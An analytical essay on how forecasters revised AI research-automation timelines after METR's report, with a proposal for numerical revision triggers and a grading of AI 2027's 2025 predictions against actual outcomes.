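The public record supports the complaint about lateness, at least regarding pace. A forecaster who revised after each of Anthropic's system cards would have gone from 1.5 to 1.7 before METR gave 1.9. Someone who revises once a quarter makes the same changes all at once, which can look like panic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

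The estimate of AI's share, however, was new. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the September figure of 1.5 implies an AI-attributable speed-up of 1.36. If AI caused 40%, it implies only 1.15, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. The November conclusion therefore depended heavily on METR's guess of 80%, which is also the part outsiders can least check. Forecasters had good reason to raise their estimates of the current pace earlier than they did, but less reason to treat the cause as settled on the basis of METR's guess.

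Discounting the companies' predictions was also sensible, up to a point. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. Todd's results suggest lengthening company timelines, but not ignoring them.

Most of the forecasters who changed their minds together were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. An error in the report would have moved their forecasts in the same direction. Mother Jones notes that critics question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic when its access depends on the company's cooperation. Naam's data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google come from a different source and point towards slower automation, so forecasters who shifted their estimates by years because of METR's report should have shifted them back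 at least somewhat because of his data.

Lifland moved the median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher by about three years in one step. The direction was right if METR's figures are even roughly correct, but the size of the change is harder to defend because it depends on both the high estimate of AI's share and a further assumption about how much research ability AI still lacks.

### Making revisions checkable

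A forecaster can decide in advance what would change their mind. In spring 2025, Kokotajlo said he would wait for the summer and shorten his timelines if METR's trend was clearly accelerating by then. This was better than no commitment, but he didn't say what doubling time would count as clear acceleration, so nobody could check whether the summer's data had met the condition.

A forecaster could set a numerical trigger for revising an ECI forecast. Epoch's line reached 168 in mid-November 2026 and rises 14 points a year, so it predicts 175 in May 2027. If the slope doubled in November, the prediction would be 182. If the doubled slope starts with a 10% probability and the typical error is 3 points, it becomes more likely than the old slope only if the record in May is above about 181. Writing this threshold down now prevents the forecaster from deciding in May that a lower score, such as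 178, is enough.

Forecasts of the slope of progress can be checked sooner than forecasts of automation, and a surprise in them is easier to interpret. The AI Futures group could tell how surprised to be in November only because its model gave probabilities for the pace of progress in that month. A forecaster who publishes only a median date in 2030 could have been equally wrong about November without anyone noticing. Researchers had already tried to forecast acceleration directly in METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Such a forecast needs a named index, fixed dates for both slopes, and a rule for missing data. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making its prediction at all, but wished the company had defined it more precisely and added predictions for the years leading up to it.

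Forecasters also need to check their old forecasts against what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario's predictions. They estimated that overall progress on numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
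|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably none substantially larger than GPT-4.5's |

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging over categories, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so anyone can try other weights.

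The grade also depends on which forecast counts as the original. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error. The forecast looks accurate by the first comparison and much too fast by the second. Readers saw the graph, so it is fairest to grade the published curve and report the corrected one next to it.

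Lifland and Kokotajlo also turned the grade into a forecast to compare with those from their existing methods. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

This extrapolation assumed that reality would stay behind the scenario by a similar margin, but nine months later the group judged the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the group had judged AI's contribution to software research to be behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They lowered it after reconsidering that period, not because of anything AI did afterwards. The November figure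 came from a different method, based on METR's report. To find out how much of the swing was real, the group would have to apply the same method to both dates and publish the result next to its original grades.
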